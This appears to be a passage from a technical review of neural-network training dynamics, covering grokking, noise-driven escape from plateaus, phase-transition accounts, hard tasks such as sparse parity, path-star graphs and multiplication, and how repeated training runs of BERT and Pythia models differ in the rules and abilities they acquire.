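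These disturbances are large. Each round of swaps changes about 2 per cent of a layer's weights, which moves the layer's weight vector by about 20 per cent of its length if the weights average zero. Noise of 0.01 moves typical weights of 0.065 by about 15 per cent. The experiment shows that the delay depends on the route training takes, but disturbances this large could carry a network over a barrier, speed it across a flat region, or break up the memorising solution so that the network learns again from a better starting point.

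### Escape from a prepared trap

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that grokking networks do cross a barrier, and that SGD noise carries them over it. They trained a linear network with 170 weights in three layers to learn two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8, using an L2 penalty of strength β.

With three or more layers, this penalty can create a barrier to learning a weak feature, for the same reason that it created one around zero weights in Kerr Winter and Janssen's networks. Ersoy and Wiesner first used a penalty strong enough to make the network drop the weaker feature, then lowered β to 0.32 and continued training. The network went about 5,500 epochs without learning the weaker feature, then learned it abruptly. A network that had dropped both features needed more than 10,000 epochs to learn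 them one after the other. A network starting from random weights learned both in about 10 epochs, so only networks that had first been made to drop a feature were trapped.

To test whether noise drives the escape, they used the Arrhenius law, in which the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the inverse of the temperature. The effective temperature here is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, η/B, so the logarithm of the escape time should rise linearly with B/η. They measured the escape time at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, averaging 50 runs at each, and a straight line fitted the results with R² = 0.991.

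This evidence is less decisive than it looks, because the learning rate also sets the size of the steps. With steps a tenth as long, even a smooth descent takes ten times as many epochs. At these five learning rates, that effect alone would fit a straight line with R² = 0.91. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would have avoided most of the problem, but every run used a batch size of 64.

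The height of the barrier is also in doubt. The slope of the line implies a height of 0.15, while Ersoy and Wiesner calculate 0.003 for the lowest route out. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space. But in their formula that correction is proportional to temperature, so dividing it by temperature, as the Arrhenius law does, leaves a constant that shifts the line without changing its slope. Solving their equation at β = 0.32 gives a barrier of 0.028. It also gives a penalised loss of 0.340 with the weaker feature and 0.320 without it, so by their formula the network moves to a solution with a better fit but a higher penalised loss.

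Another experiment resembles grokking more closely. The network trained on 25 examples, and its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs before falling sharply. The stated batch size of 64 is larger than the training set, so batch noise could not have caused the escape unless the batches repeated examples at random.

### A phase transition or a slow drift

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare grokking to a first-order transition, such as the freezing of water. At such a transition, one state replaces another as the state with the lower free energy, but a barrier between them can delay the change. According to Zhang, Shang and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues trained two-layer networks with thermal noise and found memorisation and generalisation at separate free-energy minima. *Evidence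 of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds that Rubin and colleagues' simulations showed mixed phases and hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its past. Zhang, Shang and colleagues reject this account for their transformer, but suggest that the different networks and data may explain the disagreement. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, also assumes thermal noise but compares grokking to a chemical reaction driven by entropy, which is closer to the glass account.

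Physicists identify a true phase transition by checking whether the change sharpens as the system grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to modular addition with moduli from 53 to 397. They trained 50 networks for each combination of modulus and share of the addition table used for training, and measured how much of the variation in each network's internal activity lay in its five strongest directions. As the modulus grew, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper and stayed near a training share of 0.4. The differences between runs also kept growing with the modulus, and a power law fitted this growth much better than a curve that levels off.

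It is still unclear what kind of transition this is. One statistic suggested a first-order transition for the two largest clocks, but the runs near the boundary did not split into two groups, as they should if two distinct states coexisted. Bi and colleagues tested only one curve that levels off. Their data show where networks end up within 40,000 steps, but not how a network crosses from one state to the other.

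Training can drift slowly even without noise or a barrier. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyses gradient flow with weak weight decay of strength λ. Training first behaves as if there were no weight decay and reaches a connected set of critical points. After a time of order 1/λ, it begins to drift along this set towards smaller weights.

The network with two weights, a and b, and loss (ab − 1)²/2 shows the two timescales. Adding the penalty λ(a² + b²)/2 makes the difference a² − b² shrink as e^(−2λt). A network that starts near (2, 0.5) settles close to the curve ab = 1 within a few units of time, but the difference takes 230 units to shrink to 1 per cent of its initial value if λ is 0.01, and 2,300 if λ is 0.001. The network computes nearly the same function throughout this slow drift along the curve, but in a larger network the drift could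 lead from a memorising solution to a generalising one.

### What each account predicts

| Account | More noise | More weight decay | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass relaxation (Zhang, Shang and colleagues) | Shorter delay if it restores movement | No clear prediction | Shorter delay, if fewer memorising states remain |
| Noise-driven escape (Ersoy and Wiesner) | Exponentially shorter delay | Longer delay, because the barrier grows | Shorter delay if the weak feature becomes clearer |
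| First-order transition (Rubin and colleagues) | Shorter delay if there is a barrier to cross | Sudden change at a critical strength | Sudden change at a critical amount |
| Slow drift (Boursier and colleagues) | None needed | Delay inversely proportional to its strength | No general prediction |

Noise cannot be essential to grokking. Zhang, Shang and colleagues trained their transformer on the whole training set at every step, which removes batch noise, and it still grokked. These runs therefore cannot be explained by a long wait for random noise to push the network over a barrier, as in Arrhenius's law, though the steps of an adaptive optimiser such as Adam might be long enough to jump one.

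The effect of weight decay is also evidence against noise-driven escape as the explanation for delayed generalisation on modular arithmetic. Chan and colleagues found that networks generalised sooner with weight decay than without it, but in Ersoy and Wiesner's model a stronger penalty raises the barrier, which should delay escape. The drift account correctly predicts that weight decay speeds up generalisation, but networks can also generalise without their weights shrinking. Zhang, Shang and colleagues built an optimiser, WanD, that applies the idea behind their sampling method using only the training loss. Networks trained with it generalised after about 2,000 steps, with almost no delay between training and test accuracy, while the total length of their weights grew to about 175. In ordinary training, a length of 30 is enough to prevent most grokking.

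The effect of data size is the least useful evidence for choosing between the accounts, because most of them are compatible with the finding that training on a larger share of the table shortens or removes the delay. Overall, the evidence on modular arithmetic favours slow movement without a high barrier, though it does not settle whether "glass" is the right name for it.

### A plateau that noise prolongs

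Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, studied a delay in which the training loss stays high, unlike in grokking. Each input string in the task has K possible answers, and a second input, the selector, determines which is correct. A network that ignores the selector can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/K, for a loss of log K, or 3.0 when K = 20. The loss can reach zero if the network uses the selector.

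The loss of small transformers fell to almost exactly log K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for hundreds or thousands more, and then dropped sharply. The length of the plateau depended on the number of training examples, D, and hardly at all on K. Between 3,000 and 36,000 examples, it grew as D^1.19, from 450 to 8,750 steps, or from about 19 to 31 passes over the data. More data shortens the delay on modular addition because it covers more of a fixed table, but here it adds new pairs to learn.

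As in grokking, the network made hidden progress during the plateau, before the visible jump. About halfway through the plateau, shuffling the selectors between examples began to raise the loss, so the network had started to use them. At that point none of 200 sampled strings had more than 80 per cent of its answers right. Average accuracy was 15 per cent with K = 10 and 8 per cent with K = 20, slightly above the 10 and 5 per cent expected from guessing.

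Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the run did not escape. If the network had been trapped behind a barrier, the noise added by a higher learning rate should have helped it escape. Batch size had a smaller and less regular effect. The network needed about 410,000 training examples, counting repeats, to escape with batches of 128 or 256, 742,000 with batches of 32, and 512,000 with batches of 512. The increase at 32 fits the idea that noise slows escape, but the increase at 512 does not, because larger batches produce less noise.

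Most of these results come from a single random seed. In the settings with three seeds, the waiting time varied widely, with a standard deviation between 22 and 71 per cent of its average. With 20,000 examples, the average wait rose from 5,750 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003, which is evidence that a higher learning rate lengthens the wait. With 5,000 examples and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.01, the wait showed no clear trend.

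This variation makes it hard to tell a slow run from a trapped one. In a version of the task with two selectors and 200,000 examples, the network was still on the plateau after 100,000 steps. The fitted law, extrapolated to this case, predicts an escape after about 67,000 steps, so the run may have been trapped or only somewhat slower than average.

### Why noise can speed or slow an escape

One possible explanation is the local shape of the loss landscape. Noise can carry a network over an energetic barrier that gradient descent cannot climb, but Sahasrabudhe's network faced no such barrier because its plateau was near a saddle. The lowest Hessian eigenvalue there was about −0.005 and the highest about 2.8, so the way down was very shallow compared with the walls around it. During the escape the highest eigenvalue rose to between 30 and 80, so the valley narrowed along the way out. Noise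 pushes weights away from narrow stretches, as in the toy valley of Di Carlo and colleagues.

Adding a downward slope to that valley shows how noise can hold a network at a saddle. Let the loss be

½g(y)x² − ½cy², with g(y) = g₀(1 + ry²),

so that the way out runs along y and the valley narrows as y grows. At temperature T, noise in x pushes the weights back towards y = 0 with an average force of about Try, while the slope pushes them outwards with a force of cy. A small displacement therefore grows at the rate c − rT.

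With c = 0.005 and r = 9, which makes the walls ten times as steep at y = 1, a displacement grows tenfold in 460 units of time without noise. With noise at T = 0.0004, the same growth takes 1,640 units. Above T = 0.00056 the displacement shrinks, because noise has turned the saddle into an entropic barrier.

This explanation fits the measurements but remains untested. A higher learning rate also lengthens the steps, which can make training unstable in a narrow valley, and that may be why the run at 0.005 failed. Sahasrabudhe proposes adding equal noise in every direction while keeping the task and learning rate the same, but did not run the experiment.

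The kind of noise matters too. Batch noise almost disappears once a network has memorised its examples, so using a smaller batch then adds little noise. Batch noise is strong on the log K plateau, where the network still gets most examples wrong. Chan and colleagues instead added noise directly to the weights, where it kept its full strength. A result about adding noise in one of these experiments therefore may not hold in another.

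### How far the toy tasks carry

Modular arithmetic has an exact rule, correct labels and a table small enough that the network can see the same examples thousands of times. Other researchers have reported grokking in vision, language and molecular tasks, but the tests of glass relaxation described here all used small transformers on modular arithmetic. Chan and colleagues leave open whether their intervention would work on realistic vision or language models.

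Two networks with perfect test accuracy can have learned different solutions. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two networks that both scored 100 per cent on modular addition, one trained with AdamW and the other found by Wang–Landau sampling. They then trained both to memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train them on the original sums. Accuracy on the original test sums fell to about 75 per cent in the AdamW network and 95 per cent in the other. The comparison used one starting network of each kind, with ten repetitions of the later training, and the two networks began with different training losses. It still shows that a network can move from memorising to a rule that later training easily damages.

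These tasks also favour the intended solution, which other tasks may not. For x + y and x² + y, most of the weight space with low training loss belongs to networks that generalise, so slow relaxation leads towards the rule. For a third rule, x³ + xy² + y modulo 67, the most common networks with low training loss failed on the test examples, and ordinary training never learned the rule. Relaxation leads to the most common kind of solution, so if most networks that fit the pictures of stars and moons do so by location, there would be no reason to expect a switch to shape after longer training.

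## Experiments in which the intended solution is never found without help

A network that never learns the intended solution may be unable to represent it. Sahasrabudhe also trained linear networks on the selector task, and their loss never fell below log K, because using the selector requires a nonlinear computation. No better solution existed for those networks, so they were not trapped. Parities, path-finding on small graphs and multi-digit multiplication are better tests because the networks that researchers train on them can represent the solutions. A failure on these tasks must therefore come from the training method, the data or the training time.

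### Parity, where a flat loss hides progress

A sparse parity is the product of k of the n inputs, with k much smaller than n. The network has to learn which k inputs matter, and getting only some of them right gives predictions no better than chance, because different parities are uncorrelated.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 network configurations on fresh examples, with up to 30 inputs and products of up to four of them. SGD reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, for every configuration and batch size, with at least one of four learning rates. Networks barely wide enough to represent the product were less reliable. They needed batches of at least 16 examples, and some runs ended without reaching the best solution.

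On small problems, the learning time grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, and on larger ones it grew faster. The loss stayed flat for most of a run and then dropped suddenly. Three results count against explaining this pattern as a random search that eventually happens upon the answer. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when their batches differed. Widening the network to as many as three million neurons did not reduce the learning time in proportion, as it would have if each neuron searched independently.

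Barak and colleagues attribute the delay to a small difference between gradients. In a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient is larger for the weights of inputs in the product than for the other weights. With 31 inputs, their formula gives sizes of 0.072 and 0.0025 for a product of two, and 0.0025 and 0.0003 for a product of four. The gradient from a single example is far noisier, with a typical size of 0.7, so the signal exceeds the noise only after about 100 examples for a product of two and about 80,000 for a product of four.

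Before the loss starts to fall, the relevant weights drift steadily while the others wander. The loss falls only once the relevant weights are larger than all the others. Barak and colleagues saw this drift in networks whose loss and accuracy had not yet changed. Their proof for ReLU networks covers only special starting weights and very large batches, although training worked without either.

### Path-star graphs and the lost first step

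In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a path-finding task that looks much easier than parity. The task uses a path-star graph, which has several arms of equal length leading out from a start node. The network receives the graph and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from start to goal.

```
         3 → 9 → 4
       ↗
     7
       ↘
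         5 → 1 → 8  (goal)
```

The input lists a graph's edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal. For example, if the edges are 1→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→1, 3→9 and 7→5, the start is 7 and the goal is 8, then the correct path is 7, 5, 1, 8. Tracing this path backwards from the goal involves no choices, because the only edge into 8 comes from 1 and the only edge into 1 comes from 5. If the network works forwards, it must choose once, between 5 and 3 as the first step.

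Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each token from the input and the correct tokens before it. Given the correct first step, 5, the network can find 1 by looking up the edge that begins with 5, and then find 8 in the same way. This lookup doesn't require the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. Once the network has learned the lookup, the later nodes have almost no loss and slope. Only the first step still has a substantial loss, which is ln 2 (about 0.69) if the network guesses between two arms.

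Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a recurrent model, on 200,000 graphs. The networks generally fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same size they chose the right arm no more often than chance. When given a random first step, they followed that arm to its end 96 to 100 per cent of the time, except on graphs with 20 arms, which were hard even to fit. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model with 36 layers, on new graphs.

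| Arms | Nodes per arm, with the start | Chance | Standard training | First step as the only target | Placeholders in the answer | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

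Reversing the path lets the network find each node with a single lookup. It then learns to write 8, 1, 5, 7 and never has to choose between arms. The examples contain the same information as before, in a different order.

The placeholder method, called teacherless training, replaces the correct earlier tokens in the input with a meaningless symbol, so the network can no longer look up the next node from the previous one and has to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then the earlier ones. The method failed on the largest graphs. Only one of the networks that started from random weights learned this way, on the smallest graph.

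Training on the first step alone did not help, so finding that step is hard even without the rest of the path. The later nodes could have helped by giving the network something to learn from at each stage of the search, but the shortcut lets it predict them without searching.

### Making the graph task learnable

These networks could reach a low training loss by memorising the first steps of 200,000 graphs. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) prevented this by generating new graphs throughout training. A small transformer with eight layers still failed after 100 million examples, even on graphs with nine nodes. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to label those nodes, so each labelled graph appeared about 275 times on average, though nearly always with its edges in a different order.

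Frydenlund then showed that small changes make the task learnable with teacher forcing. One change was to list each arm's edges in order, while still mixing the arms together. This helps because this type of transformer can pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so it needs different procedures depending on which of two linked edges comes first.

Another change was to hide or replace some of the correct tokens during training. If the network has to predict 1 when 5 is hidden, it must work back from the goal, which is also part of finding the first step. A third change was to train the network at each position to rank the remaining path nodes, nearest first, above all other nodes.

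Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut is not the only cause of the failure, and that training does not have to prevent the shortcut if the targets also reward parts of the search. This narrows the original claim. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that next-token prediction would also fail on more complex planning tasks, such as writing a story whose ending explains its beginning, but acknowledge that they did not show this. Frydenlund's methods worked less well on larger graphs, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that teacherless training, another proposed remedy, did not work consistently.

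### Multiplication without the middle digits

Long multiplication builds each digit of the answer from products of single digits. For 12 × 34, the units digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens come from 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1, and the hundreds from 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two factors, counted from the right starting at 0, digit k of the answer is the last digit of

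Σ aᵢbⱼ + carry, with the sum over all pairs where i + j = k.

For two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products, four directly and six through the carry.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer to write the product of two four-digit numbers, starting from the units. Fewer than 1 per cent of its answers were right, and a network with 12 layers did no better. Both soon learned the first two digits and the last, and later the third, but never the fourth to seventh. Guessing those four digits uniformly at random would give the right product once in 10,000 attempts.

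The experimenters then changed single digits of the factors and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failed network, the predictions for the middle digits did not depend on all the digits they should.

The same small network reached 100 per cent accuracy when its training examples initially included the intermediate steps. For 12 × 34, these were 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360, and the sum of the two. After each pass through the data, the experimenters removed a few more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. By then the network did the steps internally. Heads in its first layer each attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product, and heads in the second layer collected the products needed for the current digit.

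Bai and colleagues also report perfect accuracy without written intermediate steps when they add an auxiliary loss. This extra training term rewards the network if a linear formula can recover the running sum, Σ aᵢbⱼ + carry, from its internal activity.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the distant dependencies come from writing the problem as a single line of digits. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. This supports the view that the difficulty comes from finding the solution rather than from its size, but it doesn't show that a transformer reading a line of digits could find the solution unaided.

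### Gradient starvation

An easy feature can slow the learning of another feature that is equally reliable. Pezeshki and colleagues called this gradient starvation in 2021. Suppose a classifier tells stars from moons using two features, location and shape, that both always point to the right answer in the training pictures. Location is the stronger signal, so the classifier's score for the right answer is z = 3w₁ + w₂, where w₁ is the weight on location and w₂ the weight on shape. The cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classifiers, is ln(1 + e^(−z)). Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the weights according to

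dw₁/dt = 3/(1 + e^z) and dw₂/dt = 1/(1 + e^z).

If both weights start at zero, w₂ initially grows at a rate of 0.5. After 100 units of time, z has reached 6.9, with location contributing 6.2 and shape 0.69. By then w₂ grows at a rate of only 0.001, because the pictures are already classified correctly by a wide margin and relying more on shape would barely reduce the loss. If shape had been the only feature, w₂ would have reached 4.6 in the same time.

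No barrier stops w₂ from growing, and the loss falls throughout training. But location contributes nine times as much as shape however long this model trains, so the classifier follows location whenever the two disagree.

Kirichenko and colleagues replied in 2022 that a network relying on a shortcut has often learned the intended feature too, but its last layer doesn't use it. Retraining only that layer, on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer, can then be enough to correct the network. In the toy classifier, for example, both features are already available and only the two weights need to change. With cross-entropy loss, retraining a single layer like this is a convex problem, so it has no bad minima.

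This remedy is less promising for multiplication. Bai and colleagues used a linear formula to estimate the running sum from the internal activity of the failed and successful networks, and the errors were much larger for the failed one. If the network has not computed the sum, changing its last layer cannot supply it. The path-star networks may have the same problem, since they failed even when the first step was their only target.

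### Intermediate targets and the slope towards the solution

Most of the fixes reward the network for completing part of the solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan estimate how much this can help. Suppose finding the first step takes five operations in a row, and each could be any of ten. If the answer is right only when all five are right, a search has to consider 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. If each operation has its own target, the search needs at most 50 trials. This estimate is a worst case for path-star graphs, because all the operations there are the same backward lookup, so a network that reused one operation would have only ten possibilities to try.

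The auxiliary loss for multiplication has a similar effect on the slope. The fourth digit from the right comes from the sum of four products and a carry. A network that can compute one of these products can account for about a quarter of the variation in the running sum, so the auxiliary loss falls noticeably. One product barely helps to predict the digit itself, because the other three can change the last digit of the sum to anything. If we ignore the carry, knowing one product lowers the average loss on that digit by only about 0.006, from 2.30. Without the auxiliary loss, the slope towards computing one product is therefore very slight until the network can compute the others.

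Intermediate targets help only if the network must carry out the step to predict them. Standard training on path-star graphs includes every node of the path, but when the network has to predict node 1, it has already seen node 5 and can look up the answer. Reversing the path or hiding the earlier nodes makes the same nodes useful targets. This resembles the staircase functions, where each easy term makes the next one easier to find.

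A curriculum, which presents easier examples before harder ones, can also build up a solution in stages. One such curriculum gradually removes the intermediate steps from multiplication examples. For path-star graphs, training could begin with a single node between the start and the goal. The model could then find the first step by looking up the node before the goal, and each node added to the arms would require one more lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan kept the size of the graphs fixed within each experiment, so they did not test this.

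The most reliable fixes require someone to know the solution in advance. Adding the auxiliary loss required knowing that a running sum would help, and reversing the path required knowing that the search is easy when it starts from the goal. Miller and Wales's repair of a model protein had the same limitation. Hiding random tokens requires much less knowledge of the task, but it worked only on small graphs.

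### Too little data or too little time

Some failures that look like traps come from a shortage of examples. Barak and colleagues trained a network to compute parity, using fixed training sets of different sizes. It learned the rule from a large set, generalised after a long delay on intermediate sets, and failed on the smallest. Wrong labels can have a similar effect. When a fifth of the labels were wrong in Sahasrabudhe's selector task, the network needed 16 times as many training examples to leave the plateau.

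*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) suggests that SGD could prefer a simple, misaligned solution for part of training even if the intended one has a lower loss, as a Bayesian learner can when it has few examples. This depends on the hypothesis that SGD's preferences change during training the way a Bayesian learner's change with more data. This kind of failure should disappear with more data or longer training.

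Lack of data does not explain the path-star results. Frydenlund's transformer failed with 100 million fresh examples, and GPT-2 Large learned from 200,000 reversed paths but not from the same number of forward paths. The reversed and forward examples contain the same information, so the difference must come from how training uses it.

Insufficient training time is harder to rule out. Frydenlund's runs lasted about 98,000 steps, and networks can take about that long to learn parity. According to Frydenlund, Hu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a parity problem can be rewritten as finding the first step on a path-star graph, which suggests that the first step is at least as hard to learn as parity. Unaided training might therefore eventually succeed on small graphs, after a delay that grows steeply with graph size.

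The multiplication results leave the same doubt. Bai and colleagues argue that larger models do not solve the problem, citing a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a model with two billion weights levelled off at 95 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning. But that is far above the less than 1 per cent that Bai and colleagues' own networks reached. They describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum because its loss stopped falling while the middle digits were still wrong, but parity networks have similarly flat loss curves shortly before they succeed.

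## Repeated runs of language models

Nobody knows the lowest loss a given language model could reach, so researchers cannot check directly whether its training is trapped. They can instead train the same model again with another random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If one run ends at a higher loss than another, it has missed a better solution that the same network can reach. If all runs end at the same loss, either none of them is trapped or all are trapped at about the same level. Runs with equal loss may still behave differently, so researchers need to measure behaviour separately.

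### Equal test scores, different grammar

In an early study of this kind, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a new task. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT weights. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the examples.

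All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new examples of the same kind as the training data. The experimenters then tested them on pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps of subject and object ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with an average of 19. A model gets all of these wrong if it takes the shortcut of accepting any conclusion built from the words of the first sentence, and the runs relied on this shortcut to different degrees.

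Small differences between runs can come from the test itself, because equally good models score differently on a finite set of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT on another task. The standard deviation of the error rates was 0.80 percentage points, and would fall to an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. The differences in grammar are too large to explain this way. If all 100 models had a true accuracy of 19 per cent, even a test of only 100 sentences would give a standard deviation of about 4 points, but McCoy and colleagues measured 17.

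Some failures hardly varied between runs. Every run scored 4 per cent or less on passive sentences, where the shortcut makes a model wrongly infer "the student stopped the doctor" from "the student was stopped by the doctor". Guessing would give 50 per cent. Training would look reproducible from this category alone, although all 100 models had learned the wrong rule.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape contains many equally attractive local minima. They did not look for these minima, but later work found that the word-matching models and the more grammatical ones lie in separate basins, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023).

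### Fifty runs from scratch

The BERT runs shared nearly all their starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated all of pretraining for models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original Pythia models, an open series from the research group EleutherAI, this gave ten runs per size. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on a collection of English text with 300 billion tokens, and each seed changed both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the texts.

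Across the fifty runs, models of the same size had similar accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests, except for two 410M models that scored unusually badly. Only these two had loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the training loss. Eight other runs of that size did better, so these two were trapped in the sense that a better solution existed and they did not reach it in the time available. However, the spikes suggest that instability moved the weights into a worse region, whereas the classic worry was that training would descend smoothly into the nearest minimum.

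The runs agreed much less on individual answers than on scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for identical answers. Between seeds, kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. Two models that each got half the questions right and made independent mistakes would agree about 33 per cent of the time. The runs had therefore learned much in common.

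### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

An average over many questions can also hide an ability that only some runs have. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on numbers of 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the scores split into a low group and a high group, and the share of runs in the high group rose gradually as the networks grew. Someone who trained only one network per size would see a sudden jump at the first size whose run landed in the high group.

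One-layer networks added shorter numbers perfectly but never succeeded on the longer ones, however wide they were. They may have been unable to represent the general rule. When networks of the same size succeed with some seeds and fail with others, a lack of capacity cannot explain the failures.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a larger pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. In each of 80 runs, they gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights, then continued training the whole network on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some runs relearned how to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. The loss on the questions also split into groups, so scoring answers as right or wrong did not cause the split. The distribution of training loss across runs, however,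 had a single smooth peak.

These 80 runs shared most of their starting weights, so they are a weak substitute for 80 separate pretraining runs. The failures may also have come from too little data. Every run learned the format when questions made up more than 20 per cent of the data, and so did every run of a model three times as large trained on the 10 per cent mixture.

A third experiment tested whether the network would learn an intended rule or a shortcut. The task was to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The intended rule, which is the grammatical one, moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. The shortcut is simpler and moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data, but the structure of other training sentences indirectly favoured one rule or the other.

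When 90 per cent of those sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most networks with six layers applied it to every test sentence, but a few applied the simpler rule to every one. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently. Greater depth made each network more consistent, but the networks did not all learn the same rule. Even when all of the structural evidence favoured the grammatical rule, some seeds still ended with the simpler one after 600,000 training steps. Both rules fit the examples that matter, as shape and location did in the pictures of stars and moons, and here the seed affects which rule the network learns.

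### Random arrival times

Runs that do acquire an ability may acquire it at very different times. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, searched each of the fifty Pythia runs for the first saved checkpoint that completed a given prompt correctly. One prompt contained a sequence ending in 9, followed by the same sequence without its last number. All ten runs with 160M weights and all ten with 410M learned to supply the 9, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it sooner on average, but the step at which they learned it varied widely between seeds.

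The probability of the right answer jumped between consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the earlier network could therefore already use the right information once attention supplied it.

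This evidence concerns the last missing piece. The copied attention patterns already point to where the answer is, and the experimenters selected the heads that helped most on the same prompt. So the result does not establish that attention patterns caused the delay over the preceding tens of thousands of steps.

An artificial task gives firmer evidence. A one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of the bits at three fixed input positions. The loss dropped sharply each time the network found the positions for another output bit, and the order in which it found them varied with the random seed. With parities of eight positions, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but it converged in under 1,000 when the experimenters biased its attention towards the correct positions. The eight-position task may be harder partly because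 there are more combinations to search, with 12,870 ways to choose 8 positions out of 16 and only 560 ways to choose 3. Networks with 8 or 12 layers failed even on the three-position version.

The random timing appears to conflict with van der Wal and colleagues' observation that several basic components form between steps 1,000 and 5,000 in Pythia models, regardless of size. Both findings can be true if common abilities arrive early, with little variation in timing, and rarer ones arrive later, with more variation. Baherwani and colleagues found that even small models learned early to complete a word that had already appeared in the prompt. They tested only elementary abilities, mostly on one prompt each.

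Random variation in arrival time is also poor evidence of a barrier. In the solved model with an information exponent of 3, halving the starting overlap roughly doubles the wait, even though there is no barrier. Every Pythia seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, so the variation could come from the starting weights alone.

### A proposed rate law

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, attributes the waiting to chance events during training. He compares the arrival of an ability to nucleation, the chance formation of the first small crystal in a cooled liquid, and proposes a formula for its rate:

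J = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−βK) − D.

Here N is the number of places in the network where the ability could form, and ν is the rate of attempts to form it during training. The factor σ(c) depends on the share c of relevant examples in the training data and is zero below a minimum share. K is the number of parts still missing, β is the penalty for each part, and D is the rate at which training destroys what has formed.

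The exponential depends on the assumption that the parts bring no benefit until all are present. If each part is in place with probability e^(−β) in a given attempt, independently of the others, all K are in place with probability e^(−βK). On a parity task, one more missing part lengthened the wait at least elevenfold. Dong estimates β at about 0.23 in language models, so each additional part lengthens the wait by only 26 per cent. He concludes that real abilities do not form by blind search, because most of their parts are useful on their own and form earlier.

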